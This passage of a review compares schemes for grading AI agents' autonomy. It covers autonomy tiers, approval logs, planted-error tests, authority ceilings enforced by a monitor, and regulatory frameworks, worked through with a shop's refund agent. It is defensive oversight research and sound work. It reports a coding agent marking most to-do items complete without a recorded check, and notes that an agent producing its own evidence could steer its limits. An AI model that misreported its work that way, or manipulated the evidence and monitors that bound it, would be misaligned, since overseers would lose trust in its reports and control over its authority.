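Each Profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model version together with its orchestration code, tools, credentials, environment and owner. A copy of the refund agent that can only read test orders would need a different Profile from the copy that pays real customers. Hsu and colleagues write the scope of the claim about a deployment *D* as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

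- *T* is the autonomy tier.
- *O* is the operational design domain, a term from driving automation for the conditions in which a system should work. For the refund agent, these might be complaints about the shop's own orders.
- *A*⁺ is the set of permitted kinds of action and *A*⁻ the set of prohibited ones. Hsu and colleagues list twelve kinds, from reading data to creating other agents.
- *C* is the control envelope, which includes the approval gates, spending limits, logs and other safeguards around the agent.

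The claim is that the agent works reliably within this scope, and a test can refute any part of it. The claim fails, for example, if the agent's credentials allow an action outside *A*⁺, or if a documented safeguard is missing from the running system.

Hsu and colleagues define each tier by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it cannot continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens when it cannot continue |
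|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the work | Not applicable |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one at a time | The person carries on |
| T2 | Works through several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person carries on |
| T3 | Handles the whole task, and asks for help when unsure or at set triggers | The person takes over after a handover |
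| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system moves to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |
| U | Unprofiled: the limits, the fallback or the permitted actions are unspecified | Undefined |

Feng and colleagues' levels rank T2 and T3 agents in the opposite order. A T2 agent waits for approval, so its user is an approver (L4). A T3 agent needs no routine approval but asks for help when it is unsure, so its user is more like a consultant (L3).

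### From reading settings to independent tests

A Profile can rest on three levels of evidence. At Level 1, software reads the firm's documents and settings and drafts the Profile without running the agent, and a named owner reviews and signs it. This step can expose a conflict, such as a read-only access policy alongside a credential that allows changes. At Level 2, the firm runs test scenarios on its own agent, including hostile inputs, tool failures and requests outside the agent's domain. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests in the firm's environment and signs a report.

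A firm may have better evidence for one part of the claim than for another, so each of the four axes (tier, domain, actions and controls) gets its own level. The headline level is the lowest of them:

*L* = min(*L*<sub>T</sub>, *L*<sub>O</sub>, *L*<sub>A</sub>, *L*<sub>C</sub>).

Suppose the shop pays an assessor to test the agent's actions and controls. The shop tests the domain itself, and its only evidence that the clerk reviews refunds is its own signed statement. The levels are then 3 for actions, 3 for controls, 2 for the domain and 1 for the clerk's review. Their average is 2.25, but the headline level is 1, so a buyer can see that nobody has tested the clerk's part.

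*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) illustrates the danger of letting good results offset bad ones. It compares two rules for deciding whether a coding agent may write to a file. One rule blocks the action if any mandatory check fails or has no result. The other adds up weighted risk signals and blocks the action only if the total reaches a threshold. With example weights and an example threshold, the scoring rule let through 56 of 63 constructed cases that it should have blocked. When Zabolotnii retuned it with hindsight, it matched the first rule in every case. For yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, the two rules agree only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single signal then blocks the action, as a failed check does under the first rule.

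Strict rules still miss faults that nobody checks for. When a model from another company wrote 124 new cases, both rules passed 35 of the 79 faulty ones. A Profile has the same weakness, because taking the minimum over four axes does not reveal a route to the shop's money that its tests leave out.

### Approval logs can overrule the settings

An agent is a candidate for T2 if its software requires a person to approve every material action, but Hsu and colleagues grant T2 only if the approval log shows that reviewers give the requests real thought. If the log shows that reviewers consistently approve requests by reflex, they classify the agent as T3. They do this because people who supervise a competent automated system tend to become slow and disengaged, as decades of research on automation have documented.

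They propose several indicators of real review:

- how long approvals take, including how much the times vary
- how often reviewers edit a proposal before accepting it
- how often they reject one
- whether the screen names the specific resource that the action will affect, and shows the consequences
- how well the reviewers decided in a sample of past cases.

They also propose a planted-error test, much like Anthropic's, which they call habituation testing. The tester occasionally inserts a proposal with a significant mistake, and the software stops the action before it can do harm.

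Hsu and colleagues do not set a pass mark for any of these measures. They want field trials to establish which results should count as T2, and they want reviewers protected from employers who might use the results to punish them. They also leave open whether someone who catches planted errors will respond equally well to an unusual case in real work.

T3 is an awkward grade for an agent that has lost its T2 status. By definition, a T3 agent asks for help when it is unsure, and a person can then take over. An agent with a careless reviewer may submit every action for approval, even when it is sure, and the person who should take over is the reviewer who has stopped paying attention. Hsu and colleagues would test whether a T3 agent asks at the right moments, how long the person takes to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If a firm has tested none of this, U may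 describe the agent better than T3.

The reclassification also doesn't change the agent's permitted autonomy, and the agent may behave exactly as before. A firm should therefore report both the configured tier and the observed one, because reporting only "T3" would hide that the gate works and that a better reviewer could restore T2.

### The refund agent's combined grade

With refunds and store credit behind a single check, the settings suggest T2 for payouts above 100 dollars. The clerk accepted 996 of 1,000 logged requests, in a median time of two seconds, which suggests but does not prove that the clerk accepts requests by reflex.

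The shop would still need to find out whether the clerk ever changes an amount, what his screen shows him, and whether a second person agrees with a sample of his decisions. Most importantly, it would need to plant some bad refunds. Hsu and colleagues require evidence for T2, so the shop cannot claim it yet, and T3 is the better provisional grade.

A small shop would need to spread the planted-error test over several months. If it receives 10,000 complaints a year and a fifth call for large payouts, the clerk sees about 167 such requests a month. Adding 20 planted refunds in one month would make about one request in nine fake, and he might well notice. Over six months, about one in fifty would be fake. Even if he refused all 20, he could still be missing up to about 14% of bad refunds, since a clerk with that miss rate would refuse all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

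Payouts of 100 dollars or less need no approval, so their tier depends on what happens when the agent cannot resolve a complaint. They are T3 if tests show that the agent hands doubtful cases to the clerk and that the clerk deals with them. They are T4 if the software enforces the limits and moves to a tested safe state, such as holding all payments when the payment service fails. The shop has tested neither arrangement.

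| Payouts | What the code establishes | What the logs show | Evidence still missing | Combined grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 dollars | The clerk must accept each one (L4) | 99.6% accepted, median two seconds | Edits, screen contents, rechecked sample, planted refunds | Configured as T2, provisionally T3 |
| 100 dollars or less | No approval needed (L5) | The agent sometimes asks the clerk first | Handover tests or a tested safe state | U |

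A Profile gives the whole deployment one tier, so the shop would also have to decide whether a 40-dollar refund is a material action. Hsu and colleagues classify moving funds as irreversible, which makes it hard to argue that the refund is immaterial. If it is material, the deployment cannot be T2, even if the clerk carefully reviews the large payouts.

### A ceiling that good performance cannot raise

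A company might want to give its agent more freedom after a good record. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a limit on how far this can go. When the user first authorises the agent, the user fixes a ceiling *B*, which is the set of effects that the agent may ever have under that authorisation. At any later time *t*, the software proposes a set of permissions, and the agent's active authority is

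*P*<sub>t</sub> = *P*<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> ∩ *B*,

meaning only the proposed permissions that also lie under the ceiling.

Suppose the shop initially lets the agent pay refunds of up to 40 dollars without the clerk, and sets a ceiling of 100 dollars on that limit. After a month of correct refunds, the software proposes a limit of 150 dollars, but the limit rises only to 100. After a bad week, the software proposes a limit of 20 dollars, which takes effect immediately. Reductions need no justification, while increases up to the ceiling must meet conditions the shop set in advance. Only a new authorisation from the shop can raise the ceiling.

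Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling if certain conditions hold. The proof follows a chain of sets:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ *B*.

For the chain to hold, a monitor must intercept every protected effect, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. The request the monitor checks must cover everything the action will do. Any sub-agents must stay under a ceiling the user has set. A refund tool that adds an undisclosed 50-dollar voucher would break the first link, because the customer would receive more than the monitor approved.

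Code inspection can establish that the ceiling holds, by much the same argument as for an upper limit on an autonomy certificate. Trials and logs can then help the shop decide how much of the permitted range to use. A thousand correct refunds may justify raising the agent's limit from 40 dollars to 100, but they are not evidence that the software would block a refund above 100 dollars.

Zhang and Zhang have another reason for not letting performance evidence raise the ceiling. The agent often produces that evidence itself, through the tests it runs or the record of its own session, so it would gain some control over its own limits.

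This rule is compatible with Hsu and colleagues' reclassification, in which behaviour can move an agent to a higher tier, because the higher tier gives the agent no new permissions. It means that the agent's supervision is less effective than its settings suggest. A shop that used both schemes would respond to a T3 finding by tightening the agent's limits or improving the clerk's review.

The ceiling limits what the agent can do, but not how much it can change while keeping its authority, so Zhang and Zhang add a separate list of permitted changes. The shop might allow small edits to the prompt but not a new model. If someone swaps the model, the monitor suspends the agent's authority before its next protected action, even if that action would be well under the ceiling. Changes to tools, sub-agents, stored memory, the monitor's rules or the stage of the task can also affect whether the agent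 keeps its authority. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to releasing it may have the same model and tools, but its mistakes could now reach customers.

Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model and a proof but have not measured how the scheme performs in real use. The user must still choose the ceiling. A ceiling that is too high protects little, while one that is too low makes the agent keep stopping for a new authorisation.

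### Levels that an agent has to earn

Some schemes ask for more evidence at higher autonomy levels. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose one for coding agents. Their levels run from L0 to L4 and are separate from Feng and colleagues' levels. Each has an evidence gate, which is a set of requirements that the agent must meet before it may work at that level:

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does | Main evidence required |
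|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Applies every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files | Approves the agent's work | A record of which edits took effect, and a report of unverified work |
| L2 | Finish edits without approval for each step | Reviews only work that lacks proof or has failed a check | Proof or a warning flag for every claim that work is complete |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on one another | Audits samples | A trace of every handover, and proof for at least 95% of completion claims |
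| L4 | Merge and release code within set rules | Sets the rules and reviews audits | Signed records of where each piece of work came from, and results on tasks with known answers |

Soei would also demote an agent automatically if a model update made it hand back more unverified work and the measure of that work crossed a set limit. This resembles the reductions freely allowed under Zhang and Zhang's ceiling.

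Khan and K S built a prototype that records and classifies what agents do, and ran it on 45 sessions of one developer's work with the Copilot agent. They estimate that the agent finished without any independent check after its last edit in 23.4% of the episodes in which it edited code, though the uncertainty range is wide (17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, but only 136 of them (42.2%) had a recorded check, below the 95% that L3 would require.

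Even the 42.2% probably overstates how much of the work had proof, because the prototype could detect that a check had run but not whether it had passed. Just 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. Most were the agent's own attempts to run or look at what it had changed, and Zhang and Zhang would not allow that kind of evidence to raise a ceiling. Khan and K S plan to add a set of reference tasks with hidden tests, which would be harder for an agent to influence, and a separate layer of software to enforce the levels. They have built neither, so nobody has yet promoted or demoted an agent under the scheme.

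Tuan and Sanyal instead gather the extra evidence by simulation before deployment. Their levels run from L0, where the agent only suggests, to L3, where it acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards. Each step up requires more scenarios and a higher pass mark.

Both requirements make the test stricter. An agent that handles 93% of scenarios correctly should fail a test with a 95% pass mark. With 20 independent scenarios, it would still pass by luck about 59% of the time. With 300, it would pass only about 10% of the time. A higher pass mark would make a lucky pass even less likely.

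A pass rate can still hide a serious fault. An agent that passes 288 of 300 scenarios scores 96%, even if all 12 failures are large payments that no person approved. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by setting floors, which are conditions an agent must meet whatever its average. One such floor could be that the agent never attempts a prohibited payment.

Tuan and Sanyal approve an agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios and reject one that passes fewer than 80%. An agent in between needs human review before deployment. They publish only one pair of thresholds, rather than higher thresholds for higher autonomy levels, and describe the values as illustrative. No agent in their pilot reached 95%.

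The pilot tested ways of writing scenarios, not the certificate. Tuan and Sanyal measured how many regulations the scenarios covered and planted 25 faults in agents to see which scenarios would expose them. Scenarios built from a structured description of each industry's rules covered the regulations better but did not expose more of the faults. They exposed 40%, compared with 48% to 57% for the other methods, and the differences were not statistically significant.

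Simulation could test the refund agent before the shop has any customer complaints to learn from. Soei's approach needs a record of real work, but it could catch a decline that began months after deployment. Neither scheme tests whether the clerk reads what he approves.

### Cost, access and model updates

Level 1 of a Profile should cost little because software can read most of the settings. Hsu and colleagues expect Level 2 to be inexpensive too and Level 3 to cost more, but they have not yet measured any of these costs. Their plan allows for abandoning the scheme if even Level 1 Profiles turn out to be of little use for decisions, or expensive with few savings at scale.

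Storing the evidence is unlikely to be the main expense. Khan and K S compressed over five months of one developer's agent activity from 76 megabytes to 15, and a laptop could check the record for tampering in about a third of a second. The human work costs more, because someone has to invent the planted refunds, recheck the clerk's decisions and investigate when the settings and the logs don't match.

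An outside assessor also needs access to information that the agent's developer may not have. Only the shop has the clerk's approval log, so a developer who sells the same agent to 500 shops cannot establish T2 for all of them with one assessment. Hsu and colleagues suggest sharing the work that concerns common software. An assessor could test the platform on which many agents run, and each agent's Profile could then refer to the platform's controls. However, a fault in the platform would void every Profile that relies on it, and each shop would still have to show that its own clerk reviews requests properly.

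Sharing logs can expose secrets. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or other credentials in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Their ledger leaves out the content of messages and files, which makes it safer to share but less useful to an assessor. Such a ledger could show that the clerk accepted a refund after two seconds, but not whether the customer deserved it.

A new model can change how the agent behaves, but not which payouts the software holds. Hsu and colleagues would void a Profile after a model change that could alter the tested behaviour, while Tuan and Sanyal would void their certificate after any change to the model or code. A shop could save money by keeping the inspector's findings about the gate and repeating only the behavioural tests, if someone confirms that the gate is unchanged.

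Frequent expiry is harder for a small firm. Hsu and colleagues' two example Profiles are valid for a month at most. The refund agent's planted-error test would take six months at a realistic pace, so each monthly Profile would have to reuse results from earlier months. That is reasonable if the clerk, his workload and his screen have stayed the same. The firm could also use the approval log between tests, for instance to spot a new clerk who accepts everything in a second.

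Nobody has settled who would pay the assessor. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that firms and vendors want favourable grades, but leave the assessor's qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and oversight for later work. If the shop chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to accept a weak planted-error test. An industry fund or a regulator could pay instead. Hsu and colleagues also raise the option of having a registry recheck a sample of Profiles.

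The existing evidence has a similar weakness. In *Soei*, the first author audited the classifier by hand, using his own work sessions, and Tuan founded the company whose platform the simulation study evaluates. Both papers disclose this and report results unfavourable to their schemes, but independent trials would be more convincing.

### What official frameworks ask for

Singapore comes closer than the United States to asking for both kinds of evidence. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and issued version 1.5, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework recommends limits on agents' autonomy and access to tools, checkpoints that require human approval, and baseline testing. A firm that followed all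 these recommendations would have settings to inspect and test results to compare them with.

To address the risk of an inattentive clerk, the framework's May update added best practices and case studies on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's proposals too readily, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), advises developers entering Singapore to consider an agent's level of autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed. But the framework is guidance, and in FutureCIO's account the checkpoints and the tests are separate measures, with no combined grade that would change when they disagree. IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from MDDI, the country's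 digital ministry.

Singapore's financial regulator has concentrated on enforcement. In July 2026, it and industry partners published a reference model in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action and keeps a tamper-evident log. Hsu and colleagues see this as complementary to a Profile, because the controls would enforce the limits the Profile describes and the logs would provide evidence that those limits hold.

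In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its approach. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to foster industry-led technical standards and open protocols that let agents work together securely. The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative covers methods for testing, evaluation and assurance, and suggests that it may lead to guidance. NIST had earlier asked for outside views on security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Neither yet requires a firm to compare an agent's settings with its behaviour.

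American banks have even less guidance. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk management, and directed banks to use their broader risk-management practices instead. A bank that wrote a Profile today would therefore have to decide for itself how much human review is enough for T2.
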